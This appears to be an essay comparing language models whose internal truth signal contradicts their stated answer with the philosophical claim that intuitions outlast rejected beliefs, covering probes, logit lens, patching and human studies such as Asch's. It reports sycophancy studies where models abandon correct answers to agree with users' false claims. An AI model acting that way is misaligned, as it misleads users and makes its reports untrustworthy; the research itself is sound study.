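# When a language model's internal signal of truth contradicts its stated answer, and whether this resembles an intuition that survives its rejection

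## The comparison and the terms it needs

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the short fins at their ends. On one line the fins fold back over the shaft, as on an arrowhead, and on the other they open outward, which makes that line look longer. It still looks longer after a person measures both lines and comes to believe they are equal. Some philosophers, including George Bealer, hold that an intuition can likewise persist after a person comes to believe it is false.

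Something outwardly similar happens in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when one user asks for the capital of Australia, but agrees when another user writes that the capital is surely Sydney. A researcher with access to the numbers inside the model can feed them to a probe, a simple classifier trained on other examples to separate true statements from false ones. The probe may still classify the claim about Sydney as false. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) uses the Sydney case as an illustration and reports an internal signal of error in twelve open-weight models, meaning models whose developers publish the parameters.

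A seeming is a state in which a proposition strikes someone as true, whether or not they believe it. An intellectual seeming is one that does not come from the senses. A seeming persists if it remains after the person rejects the proposition, as the look of the lines does. The internal truth signal is whatever pattern in the model's internal numbers lets a probe distinguish true from false, and the term leaves open whether that pattern is a belief, a seeming or neither. The stated answer is the answer the model outputs. A dissociation occurs when the internal truth signal favours an answer other than the stated one.

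The question is whether a model's internal truth signal relates to its stated answer as a seeming relates to a contrary belief. The two cases differ in which part is wrong, and this is clear before any experiment. In the illusion the seeming is wrong and the judgement is correct, whereas in the Sydney case the stated answer is wrong and the internal signal is correct. How much this weakens the comparison depends on what the comparison is meant to show, and judging that requires the evidence from both sides.

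### From prompt to answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them based on the surrounding text. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that one model, Gaperon, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

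A layer contains attention heads and a small feed-forward network. The attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head weighs that token and the ones before it by relevance, then adds a mixture of information from those positions to the token's hidden state. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". The feed-forward network works on each position separately. The models that Pandey examined have between 208 and 5,120 attention heads each.

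A token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The next token also depends on the final hidden state at that position. Many of the experiments therefore take their readings there.

To produce an answer, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix, which gives one output score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. If z(i) is the score of token i, the token's probability is exp(z(i)) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one.

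When an experiment offers two candidate answers, the answer margin is the difference between their output scores. If the candidates are YES and NO, the margin is z(YES) − z(NO), and YES is exp(margin) times as probable as NO under the softmax formula. A margin of 2 makes YES about 7.4 times as probable as NO, and a margin of −2 makes NO about 7.4 times as probable as YES. A user's remark can therefore shift the margin a lot without changing the stated answer, but even a small shift can change the answer when the margin is near zero.

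### Why a model agrees with a false opinion

Researchers call the behaviour in the Sydney case sycophancy, but some define it more broadly than others. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, include both flattery and excessive agreement, usually at the expense of truth. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, mean the tendency to conform to an opinion the user has explicitly stated, even an incorrect one. The comparison with intuition needs a still narrower definition. Here, sycophantic agreement means giving an answer that matches a user's false opinion when the model would have answered correctly without it. The term implies no motive. A model that would get the capital of Australia wrong anyway, and repeats whatever city the user names, does not meet this definition, so an experiment must also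 ask the same question without the opinion.

The push can be very mild. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) includes an exchange about whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans. The model correctly answers humans. The user expresses doubt and asks if the model is sure, but offers no argument or alternative answer. The model then apologizes and changes its answer to the Stegosaurus.

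Part of the explanation is how developers train these systems, which Millière and Buckner describe in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers tune it on sample conversations and then on responses that people have ranked, so that highly ranked kinds of response become more probable. One common way to use the rankings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People do not always prefer the more accurate reply, and if raters sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them to one that corrects them, the training rewards agreement. Wang and colleagues credit Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) with finding such biases in human preference data. They also note that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after wide criticism that it uncritically mirrored users' sentiments.

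Approval training is unlikely to be the only source of sycophancy. According to Wang and colleagues, models can be sycophantic with or without such training, so a sycophantic answer is not by itself evidence of what the raters liked.

### Probes and what their scores mean

Training a probe leaves the language model as it is. The researcher collects statements whose truth is already known, runs each one through the model, and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. The probe then learns from these saved states and their labels. The usual choice is logistic regression, which Genadi and colleagues write as

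p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a constant added to that sum, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples with one label and low for examples with the other. In a truth probe, the labels are "true" and "false". Genadi and colleagues used the same formula to detect sycophantic replies, but sycophancy and truth are different targets, so a probe for one is not evidence about the other.

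The weights w also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a state along it raises the probe's score. Some researchers skip the classifier and find a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for one class of examples from the average for the other, which takes less computation.

A probe's accuracy means little until it is tested on examples it was not trained on. Because a probe weighs thousands of numbers, it can fit the quirks of a small training set. Even a probe that succeeds on new examples may be detecting something that merely correlates with truth in the researcher's dataset. Millière and Buckner cite work in which truth probes did worse than chance on the negations of their training statements.

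*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared two readings from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by present standards. One was the model's answer to a direct question. The other came from an early truth probe, a linear one trained on the model's hidden states for pairs of question and answer. In one example, the model is asked whether Sting is a police officer (he sang in a band called The Police). It gives a high probability to "yes", but the probe rates "no" as more likely. No user had pressed the model, so dissociation is not limited to sycophancy.

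Many studies report a probe's success as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance; below 0.5, the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. For example, if three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

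Baez and colleagues trained probes for sycophancy, and their scores varied. One probe in Gemma-3-12B scored 0.98 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on factual disputes fell to 0.61 when tested on disputes of opinion.

An AUC measures how well a probe ranks a whole set of statements and gives little information about any one of them. A probe that scores every true statement at 0.9 and every false one at 0.7 has an AUC of 1.0, but with the usual threshold of 0.5 it classifies them all as true. Dissociation is a claim about single cases, so it also requires a threshold that still separates true statements from false ones in the new setting.

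### The logit lens and activation patching

The logit lens reads hidden states without labelled examples. A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same matrix to earlier layers, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if later layers added nothing. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, and applying the lens to the layer-20 hidden state at the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Applying the lens at every layer shows roughly how an answer developed.

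The history is rough because the matrix fits the last layer's format, and earlier layers may store information differently. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) therefore prefers the tuned lens, which first learns to translate each layer's format into the last layer's. Even with a good translation, a token that ranks high midway may drop out later, and information that the model relies on may not show up as a likely next token.

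Leaving aside a step that rescales the hidden state, the lens's answer margin and the probe's score before σ are both weighted sums of the numbers in it. The lens's weights come from the model's own output table and the probe's come from the researcher's labels, so the two sums can easily indicate opposite answers. Such a dissociation is weak evidence of an inner conflict on its own, because the model may not use the sum that the probe computes.

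Genadi and colleagues found this gap in Gemma-3-4B. Their probes on the feed-forward layers detected sycophancy with up to 97.3% accuracy. But when they pushed the model's activations along the direction from one of these probes, to try to make it keep its correct answers, its accuracy after the user's challenge was 39.6%, compared with 42.6% without the push.

A probe can only show that information can be read from a hidden state. Activation patching directly tests whether the model uses that information, by changing the state and observing the output. Lincroft and colleagues explain the method with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves a hidden state from the first prompt, then runs the second prompt with the saved state replacing the one at the same layer and position. If the output moves towards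 "Paris", the saved state contains information that distinguishes the prompts, and changing that state alone is enough to affect the output.

For sycophancy, one prompt contains only the question and the other adds the user's wrong opinion. A state can be transplanted in either direction, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that the two directions test different things. Putting a state from the bare question into the run with the opinion tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the correct answer. The opposite transplant tests whether the original state was necessary for that answer. If either of two attention heads is enough to produce the correct answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. Patching also detects only what differs between the prompts, and a transplanted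 state carries the results of every earlier layer. A successful patch may therefore show where a verdict is present but not where the model computed it.

These methods are most useful for distinguishing two ways a user's opinion could produce a wrong answer. In an override, the model computes the correct verdict, but a later step produces a different answer. In non-formation, the misleading prompt prevents the model from computing the correct verdict at all. Pandey argues for override, while Wang and colleagues describe a preference for the correct answer that never becomes strong once the user has voiced an opinion. Both findings can hold, since a probe may detect a signal that the logit lens misses. But the comparison with the Müller-Lyer lines requires an override, because in non-formation the model has no correct verdict for its stated answer to contradict.

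## The argument that an intuition can outlast belief

Bealer's argument begins with a report about himself. He knows that a basic axiom of early set theory is false, yet when he considers it, it still seems true to him. He concludes that having an intuition is one thing and believing is another. Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. It can seem to a person that p while the person does not believe that p.
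2. If a seeming that p were a belief that p, even a belief of some special kind, this would be impossible.
3. So a seeming that p is not a belief that p.

Premise 2 only spells out what it would take for seemings to be beliefs, so the dispute is about premise 1.

Bealer also points to the converse case, belief without seeming. Hunt, in *Intuitions Might Not Be Sui Generis*, quotes him as saying that he believes many mathematical theorems because he has seen the proofs, although they seem neither true nor false to him. Koksvik (2011), in *Intuition, Belief and Rational Criticisability*, says he believes that πr² is the area of a circle but has no intuition that it is. Such cases show that some beliefs are not seemings, but every seeming could still be a belief, perhaps one that arrives suddenly and without reasoning. Only a seeming without a belief can rule that out, which is why Bealer needs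 the example of the set axiom.

### The set axiom and the truth schema

A set is a collection that mathematicians treat as a single object. In the wording of Chudnoff (2011), in *What Intuitions Are Like*, the naive comprehension axiom is that for every condition there is a set containing all and only the things that meet it. The condition "is a prime number below 10", for instance, gives the set {2, 3, 5, 7}. Bertrand Russell found a condition for which the axiom fails:

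- Take the condition "x is not a member of x". By the axiom, there is a set R containing exactly the things that meet it.
- So for every x, x is a member of R if and only if x is not a member of x.
- R is one of the things x can stand for. Putting R in place of x gives: R is a member of R if and only if R is not a member of R.

That is a contradiction, so there is no such set and the axiom is false.

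The axiom can go on seeming true because a condition appears to sort everything into the things that meet it and the things that don't, and a set appears to be no more than the things that meet it. The derivation proves that this thought leads to a contradiction for one odd condition, but it doesn't show where the thought went wrong. A person can therefore follow every line, give up the axiom, and still find it just as obvious on rereading it. Chudnoff reports the same experience with the claim that there is a set of all ordinals, the numbers that mark positions in an ordering and continue past the finite ones. He knows that no such set exists, because it would have an ordinal larger than all its members, yet that ordinal would have to be one of them.

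Bealer's other example is the naive truth schema, the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". The schema implies that L is true if and only if L is not true, which is again a contradiction, known as the Liar paradox. Bealer says that the schema still seems true to him, although he no longer believes it.

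All of this evidence consists of philosophers' reports about what happens when they consider a sentence, and these reports differ. Koksvik doubts that people really have an intuition of the set axiom in some of its common wordings, including one very close to Chudnoff's. He substitutes a different principle: if every F is a G and every G is an F, then the set of the Fs is the set of the Gs. This principle also leads to Russell's contradiction, though it sounds like a harmless remark about identity. If F and G are both "is not a member of itself", the principle implies that the set of such things is identical to itself. By the usual rule that whatever is self-identical exists, that set exists, and it is Russell's set. The argument needs only one example, and Koksvik invites readers to use a different one if they find it more convincing.

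### Presentations

Bealer's argument is only that a seeming is not a belief, and other philosophers have tried to say what it is. In *The Intellectual Given*, Bengson (2015) holds that intuitions and perceptual experiences are both presentations, conscious states that directly present the world as being a certain way. He distinguishes presentations from what he calls seemings, but his presentations are seemings in the sense used here, because he identifies them as cases where a proposition strikes someone as true.

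Bengson uses two imagined cases to separate presentations from inclinations to believe. Professor Smith is a convinced physicalist whose theory rules out zombies, meaning exact physical duplicates of conscious beings that lack consciousness. It still strikes her that there could be zombies, but she trusts her theory so much, and this sort of intuition so little, that she no longer feels any inclination to believe it. Dr Jones is in the opposite position. He has read decisive evidence against his theory of why the Rocky Mountain locust disappeared, and the theory no longer strikes him as true, but he is attached to it and still feels inclined to believe it. Because the cases are imagined, they can persuade only readers who agree that Smith's state of mind is possible.

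Chudnoff adds that when someone has an intuition, a proposition seems true to them and they also seem to be aware of what makes it true. He calls this presentational phenomenology. In his example, a man named Albert wonders whether every diameter of a circle determines a line of symmetry for it. Albert pictures folding a circle along a diameter, and suddenly the proposition strikes him as true. He also seems to be aware of what makes it true, namely what circles and diameters are. Similarly, someone who sees that a car is red seems to see the redness itself, whereas a blindfolded person who is told that a wall is red may believe it without any such awareness. If intuitions always have this phenomenology, then no belief or inclination is an intuition merely because it came about in the right way.

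This is the most contestable part of the account. Pickford (2019), in *Intuition as a Capacity for a Priori Knowledge*, observes that several philosophers find no distinctive feeling when they reflect on their intuitions, and concludes that it is prudent not to define intuitions by such a feeling. Bealer's argument doesn't need this part, because Premise 1 requires only that the axiom strike him as true, not that he feel the presence of sets.

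Philosophers care about the difference between seeming and believing partly because seemings may justify beliefs. Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism holds that if p seems true to a person, that person has at least some justification for believing p, as long as nothing defeats it. On this view, Bealer once had a reason to accept the set axiom because it seemed true to him, and Russell's proof defeated that reason without removing the seeming. Bengson similarly holds that a presentation can justify a belief without needing justification itself. In *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi*, Williamson attacks a related view of Paul Boghossian's by imagining a consistent bigot, to whom hateful moral claims seem obviously true and who has no contrary intuitions. If seemings justify beliefs, the bigot's beliefs are justified too. Boghossian accepts that false intuitions can give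 such beliefs some initial justification, but Williamson thinks this only makes prejudice look justified. This dispute doesn't settle whether a seeming can outlast belief, since it could do so and still be worthless as evidence.

### Koksvik's test

Koksvik accepts Bealer's conclusion but thinks the usual argument for it has a gap. Someone who learns Russell's proof comes to believe that the axiom is false, but she might still believe that it is true as well. Bealer says he doesn't believe the axiom, but a critic can reply that he has confused not believing it with believing its negation. This mistake is easy to make, and sensible people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs.

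To close the gap, Koksvik asks whether the person is open to rational criticism. Holding a belief that contradicts one's other beliefs is normally a fault of reason, while merely undergoing an appearance that contradicts them is not. His argument concerns someone who has an intuition of his paradoxical principle about sets but knows the proof against it:

1. Anyone who believes both a proposition and its negation is open to rational criticism for that alone, unless special circumstances shield them.
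2. Some people have the intuition that the principle is true and at the same time believe that it is false.
3. None of them is open to rational criticism for that combination alone.
4. Some of them are not in any shielding circumstances.
5. So some of them do not believe both the principle and its negation.
6. They do believe the negation, so they do not believe the principle.
7. So a person can have an intuition without the corresponding belief.

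In support of premise 3, Koksvik compares the intuition to an oar that looks bent in water. It is not irrational to believe the oar is straight while it looks bent. Falling short of an ideal is different from deserving criticism, even if a perfectly rational being would perhaps have no false intuitions. Koksvik adds that even if someone deserved criticism for having a false intuition, having it alongside the contrary belief would not be a further fault. Similarly, a hiker who ignores a local's advice while wearing a bowler hat can be criticized for ignoring the advice, but not for wearing the hat while doing so.

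Premise 4 matters because contradictory beliefs may be excusable when a person never considers them together. In the case of the set principle, a person can think about the intuition and the proof together. Calling the intuition a belief that one can't get rid of would not excuse the contradiction either. Koksvik describes a bereaved parent who knows that his child is dead but cannot help believing that the child is alive. On Koksvik's view, the parent is still open to rational criticism for this belief, however much sympathy he deserves.

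The same test applies to the Müller-Lyer lines. David Armstrong and George Pitcher held that perceiving is, at least usually, acquiring a belief. They could have said that a viewer who has measured the lines believes both that they are equal and that they are unequal. But the viewer would then be irrational just for looking, which is absurd. Replacing full belief with a degree of confidence doesn't solve the problem. Someone who was very confident of the set principle because it strongly seems true, and also very confident of its negation because of the proof, would have confidences adding up to more than 1, which is also open to criticism.

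Koksvik extends the argument to any belief that someone might equate with the intuition that p, such as the belief that one has some reason to accept p. A philosopher who thinks that reasons do not exist could still have the intuition without being irrational. Since having the intuition while rejecting any such belief is not irrational, Koksvik concludes that an intuition is an experience, like fear. Someone who fears a spider they know is harmless is not irrational merely for feeling afraid, though acting on the fear may be irrational.

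The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which rests on an intuition about rationality, as Koksvik acknowledges. His version still improves on Bealer's, because a person can agree that the set theorist isn't being irrational before taking any view on what intuitions are. The paper has a large limitation, though, because Koksvik sets aside the theory that intuitions are dispositions to believe, and most of his opponents now hold a version of it.

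### Inclinations to believe

Some philosophers identify intuitions with beliefs. In *Saving the Doxastic Account of Intuitions*, Nimtz (2010) motivates this view by noting that people who read a philosophical thought experiment usually come to believe something about it, and that this belief looks like the intuition. To handle the set axiom, he adopts an idea he credits to Peter van Inwagen, that having an intuition means either believing something or being inclined to believe it. Ernest Sosa, whom Pickford quotes, describes an intuition as an attraction to assent that comes from considering a proposition with understanding. On these last two views, Bealer is inclined to accept the axiom even though he rejects it.

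Bealer's defenders answer that Bealer feels no inclination at all. Chudnoff says he knows what an inclination is like, because he sometimes feels inclined to judge that the US Senate will pass a decent health care bill, and he finds nothing similar when he thinks about the set of all ordinals.

In a reply that Chudnoff discusses, Joshua Earlenbaugh and Bernard Molyneux compare inclinations to forces acting on an object. Two forces can cancel so that the object doesn't move, although both are still acting on it. Similarly, Bealer may have a component inclination towards the axiom that his knowledge of the paradox cancels, leaving no resultant inclination. Chudnoff responds that if the component inclination is unconscious, it can't be the intuition, because the intuition is conscious. If it is conscious, Bealer ought to notice it, and his opponents need to explain why he doesn't.

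Kelsall, in *Is intuition best treated as a sui generis mental state*, proposes that intuitions are inclinations to believe that arise from unconscious reasoning, which draws on a person's background beliefs. Conscious reasoning leads Bealer to reject the axiom, but his unconscious reasoning keeps producing the inclination to believe it, and will stop only if enough of his background beliefs change. Bealer rightly observes that he isn't inclined to include the axiom in his considered theory, but according to Kelsall, he wrongly infers that he has no inclination to believe it at all.

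This explanation is possible, but it requires Bealer to be wrong about a conscious state that he has examined with some care. Koksvik, who agrees with Bealer about belief, doesn't find such an oversight implausible. Introspection seems unable to settle the matter, since each side can reinterpret the other's reports. But both sides agree that the intuition is still there after Bealer has rejected it, which matters more for the comparison with language models. Kelsall's explanation depends on this, although he denies that what remains is a special perception-like state.

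### Beliefs that resist evidence

Another reply to Bealer is that beliefs can also resist evidence. Hunt mentions prejudice and some smokers' optimistic beliefs about smoking. A persisting intuition may therefore just be a stubborn belief. Hunt adds that many intuitions do not persist. A committed utilitarian may stop feeling that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and a materialist may lose the intuition that zombies are possible.

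The fading of some intuitions doesn't refute Bealer, because a single intuition without belief is enough to show that intuition doesn't require belief. Hunt anticipates this reply and argues that a few examples can't support a general distinction, since perhaps only mathematical intuitions persist and the others are ordinary beliefs. Hunt's argument seems right as far as it goes, because Bealer's examples come from logic and set theory and don't show that moral or political intuitions also outlast belief.

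Helton (2015), in *Two Worlds, One Mind*, objects to an argument she finds in work on perception, that an experience cannot be a judgement if it can exist alongside an explicit judgement to the contrary. She replies that explicit judgements can conflict with each other. One of her examples is the Monty Hall problem, where a contestant chooses one of three doors, only one of which hides a prize. The host always then opens another door with a worthless object behind it and offers the contestant the remaining door. Most people think that switching makes no difference, but the original door wins a third of the time and the remaining door wins two thirds of the time. Helton suggests that a person may work this out and accept it, yet for a while go on judging that switching doesn't matter. Another of her examples is a philosopher who wears lucky socks to a job talk while knowing that they aren't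 lucky.

If Helton is right, a seeming that coexists with a contrary judgement could still be a belief. Koksvik's test survives because he assumes that contradictory beliefs are open to criticism, not that they are impossible. The test may even distinguish between Helton's examples. The philosopher who acts on the superstition seems a little irrational. Someone who knows the right answer to the Monty Hall problem but still finds the wrong one compelling does not, which suggests that the wrong answer's remaining appeal is closer to a seeming than to a belief.

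Helton separates the two differently, arguing that a state is a belief only if the person can rationally revise it in response to any sufficiently strong evidence available against it, even if they never do. Her main example is a short film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which simple shapes move around and viewers see the smaller ones as fleeing from a triangle. Viewers know that shapes do not flee, but the impression stays, even for researchers who have watched the film many times. A similar display produced impressions of intention equally in Germans and in the Shuar, a people who live by hunting and gardening. Helton concludes that the impression is not a judgement. That conclusion would be harder to draw about the set axiom. Bealer's intuition has survived one proof, but no comparable research shows that a better understanding of sets couldn't remove it, and Kelsall expects that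 it could.

### Memory and hedging

A sceptic might also suspect that the intuition doesn't persist, and that Bealer mistakes a memory of the axiom seeming true for a present seeming. Chudnoff, answering a different objection, distinguishes having the intuition that 1 + 1 = 2 from later recalling the belief it led to. Ordinary speech uses "intuition" for both. Bengson likewise notes that people attribute intuitions to a colleague who is laughing at a joke and isn't thinking about the topic. So saying "I still have the intuition" is weak evidence of a conscious state.

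The suspicion is easy to rule out for the Müller-Lyer lines. A person can measure the lines before the fins are added, and so believe from the start that they are equal. If they look unequal as soon as the fins appear, the person can't be remembering an earlier impression that they were unequal. Intuitions can be checked in a similar way. Someone who has already learned that there is no set of all ordinals might consider the claim properly for the first time and find that it strikes them as true. Without such cases, the reply to the sceptic rests on reports from people like Bealer and Chudnoff that the claim strikes them afresh each time.

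Pickford suggests a different deflationary account, in which "it seems to me that p" is usually a cautious way of judging that p, as when someone who doubts the lighting says that a tie looks green. This fits many everyday uses of "seems", but Bealer says the set axiom seems true while flatly denying it. Pickford says that in this case a momentary judgement differs from what the person knows on reflection. Bealer would then have two contradictory judgements, and Koksvik's test raises the same difficulty again.

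### What the illusion establishes

Bealer and his allies rely heavily on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal. Williamson grants that this is a fairly uncontroversial case of appearance without belief. But he disputes Boghossian's further claim that the appearance can remain even when the disposition to believe has gone. Williamson suggests that vision still disposes the viewer to judge the lines unequal, and that the viewer, who knows they are equal, inhibits this disposition without losing it.

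Williamson also questions how firmly the appearance persists. Experiments indicate that various cues, and possibly habituation, can weaken the illusion, in some cases almost to nothing. Alex, a grey parrot who could answer questions about which of two coloured lines was bigger, may have lost the illusion after repeated exposure. Boghossian cites parrots, pigeons and insects as creatures that experience the illusion but presumably have no dispositions to believe. Williamson replies that the evidence for the animals' illusion is that they behave as if one line were longer, and behaving as if something were true is a mark of believing it. These experiments therefore can't isolate an appearance from a disposition to believe.

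Against this, Boghossian's side can cite Bengson's example of a physicalist who still has an intuition but is no longer tempted to assent to it. Williamson would say his own experience is different. He knows that a certain principle about colours leads to paradox, and it still seems true to him only in the sense that he feels a slight temptation to assent to it, which he easily overrides.

His criticism does not refute Bealer's premise 1 in the visual case, because that premise concerns belief and not dispositions to believe. It does count against using the illusion to prove the stronger claim that an appearance is a separate kind of state, one that could survive the loss of every inclination to believe. The evidence about cues and habituation is also a reason not to call the illusion permanent, since something else may weaken it even if measuring the lines does not.

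### Defining persistence

These disputes suggest a definition that is neutral about what a seeming is made of. Let C be whatever causes a person to reject p, such as a measurement, a proof or another person's testimony. A seeming that p persists through C when these conditions hold:

1. Before C, it seems to the person that p.
2. C causes the person to reject p, that is, to believe that p is false.
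3. Afterwards, while the person still rejects p, it seems to them that p when they consider the matter again.

The third condition requires a present seeming, so a memory of one is not enough. The condition applies whether a seeming is a presentation or an inclination to believe, and the seeming can be true or false. For example, if a student accepts a faulty proof that 1 equals 2 but the numbers still seem different to her, her seeming is correct.

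A seeming can persist even if it becomes weaker. Being unaffected by C is a stricter condition, which requires the seeming to be just as it would have been if C had never occurred. The intuition in Koksvik's own example persists but is affected, since he says that learning the proof somewhat changes the experience of considering his principle, though not enough to destroy the intuition. Kelsall says that his intuition that knowledge is justified true belief faded away once he understood the argument against it, so that intuition meets neither condition.

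Being unaffected by C is also much weaker than cognitive impenetrability, which means being unaffected by anything a person believes. Helton points out that some of a person's beliefs can affect a state while others do not, so a claim that a seeming is unaffected should always specify what it is unaffected by.

The two properties require different evidence. To show that the seeming persists, an observer must find it both before and after the rejection. To show that C had no effect, the observer must also know how strong the seeming would have been without C. A comparison with a case where C never happened can provide that, as when a researcher asks a language model the same question with and without the user's false opinion.

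## Human experiments on overruled intuitions and on yielding to a false majority

Bealer's argument that an intuition can outlast belief relies on what he and other philosophers notice when they consider a sentence. Psychologists have looked for traces of rejected beliefs by timing people's answers to simple questions instead of asking them to describe their own minds.

Children form theories about nature before they study science. Many think that the sun goes around the Earth, or that plants aren't alive, and later learn otherwise. If learning erases the old theory, adults should judge "The Earth revolves around the sun" to be true as quickly as "The moon revolves around the Earth". If the old theory survives, they should take longer on the sentence about the sun, because the old theory implies that it is false.

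Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, tested this on 65 college students. Each student judged 200 short statements true or false, as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy. The statements covered ten areas, including astronomy, evolution and fractions. Half were consistent, meaning that the childhood theory and the scientific one agree on whether they are true. For example, both theories imply that the moon revolves around the Earth and that the sun does not revolve around the moon. The other half were inconsistent, meaning that the two theories disagree about them, as with "The Earth revolves around the sun" and "The sun revolves around the Earth". Each half had equal numbers of true and false statements, and the sentences in the two halves were similar in form and length.

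The students did worse on the inconsistent statements in all ten areas. On average, they got about 63% of them right, compared with 84% of the consistent ones. They also took longer, about 3.8 seconds compared with 3.4. The delay ranged from a tenth of a second for inheritance to six tenths for fractions, and it was statistically significant in eight areas. When the researchers excluded wrong answers, the delay was significant in nine areas, so the students were slower on these statements even when they gave the scientific answer.

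The two researchers then published a journal article, *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), whose title states their conclusion. Scientific American reports that they tested 150 students with 200 statements of the same kinds.

### What a slow answer shows

The inconsistent statements may also be harder for other reasons. "Cold pennies are denser than hot pennies" takes some physics to judge, while "Foam is denser than brick" takes almost none. The researchers scored "Fire is composed of matter" as false, but a careful student might hesitate because a flame contains hot gas.

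Another problem is that some students may never have given up the childhood theory. The students got only 47% of the inconsistent statements about evolution right, slightly worse than guessing. Removing the wrong answers helps, but guesses are right half the time, so some of the remaining answers don't reflect an understanding of the science.

Shtulman and Valcarcel reply that students who simply relied on a childhood theory would not have felt a conflict, and so should have shown a smaller delay in areas that people learn later, such as evolution and mechanics. They report a larger delay there, 507 milliseconds compared with 375 in areas that people learn earlier. But the delays in the paper's own table average about 300 milliseconds for the later areas and 376 for the earlier ones. If the table is right, this argument fails. Response times for the wrong answers alone would better test whether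 people who give the intuitive answer register a conflict.

The best reply to the second problem comes from people who have certainly accepted the science. Shtulman and Valcarcel cite a 2009 experiment by Goldberg and Thompson-Schill, in which Yale biology professors, who believe that plants are alive, were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. They might have been slower because animals are more typical examples of living things, but even then, their expertise hasn't removed a difference that leads young children to believe plants aren't alive. In a later study, Shtulman and a co-author tested 104 younger adults and 48 older adults with an average age of 65, and concluded that childhood theories persist for more than four decades after people learn the scientific ones.

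According to *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, people with Alzheimer's disease define life by movement and make the same mistakes as preschoolers about what is alive, even with plenty of time to answer. They may have kept the childhood theory throughout their lives, and the disease may have removed whatever suppressed it. Or they may have lost what they had learned and formed the theory again from what they could see, since moving things do look more alive.

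None of these results shows a persisting seeming, in which a theory still strikes people as true while they reject it. The old theory might unconsciously make a biology professor a fraction of a second slower to call a fern alive, without the fern ever seeming lifeless to her. Brain scans have the same limitation. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* cites studies in which brain areas involved in inhibition became more active when people reasoned about counterintuitive science, "presumably because" they had to hold back an intuitive response. Even if that is right, a person can hold back a response without experiencing its content as true.

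The experiments therefore support a more modest conclusion than Bealer's: a rejected theory can still affect how people process a sentence. They cover far more people and topics than the philosophers' reports do.

### Asch's lines

In the experiments described so far, people who give the scientific answer are saying what they think. In experiments first published in 1951, Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, studied people who gave wrong answers to an easy question because everyone else in the room had done so.

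*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes a version of the experiment in which a group of male college students looked at a line on one card and were asked to pick the line of the same length from three on another card. They announced their answers in turn. All but one were following Asch's instructions, and on 12 of the 18 trials they unanimously chose a line that was wrong by 3/4 inch to 1 3/4 inches. The remaining student didn't know this. He sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own.

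Asch tested 123 students in this position, while 37 others wrote down their answers to the same questions without hearing anyone else's. On the 12 trials where the majority answered wrongly, the students who heard it were wrong 36.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for those who answered alone. Since the lines were the same, the majority must have caused nearly all of the errors. On the other six trials, where the majority answered correctly, the students who heard it made three errors in 738 judgements.

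Of the 123 students, 29 made no errors and six were wrong all 12 times, so about 95% gave the right answer against the majority at least once. The Psychologist reports that Griggs checked 20 recent textbooks and found this figure in none of them, though 16 gave the proportion who had yielded at least once.

### Three kinds of yielding

An error rate doesn't measure what the students believed when they gave a wrong answer, but Asch interviewed each of them immediately afterwards and distinguished three kinds of yielding.

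Asch described the first as yielding at the level of perception, and it was among the rarest. One student had followed the majority on every trial but one, yet insisted that he had never given an answer he thought was wrong. Asch found him sincere but doubted that the lines had looked different to him. Asch thought it more likely that such students had tried to see the lines as the others did, become confused, and adopted the majority's answer without realizing it.

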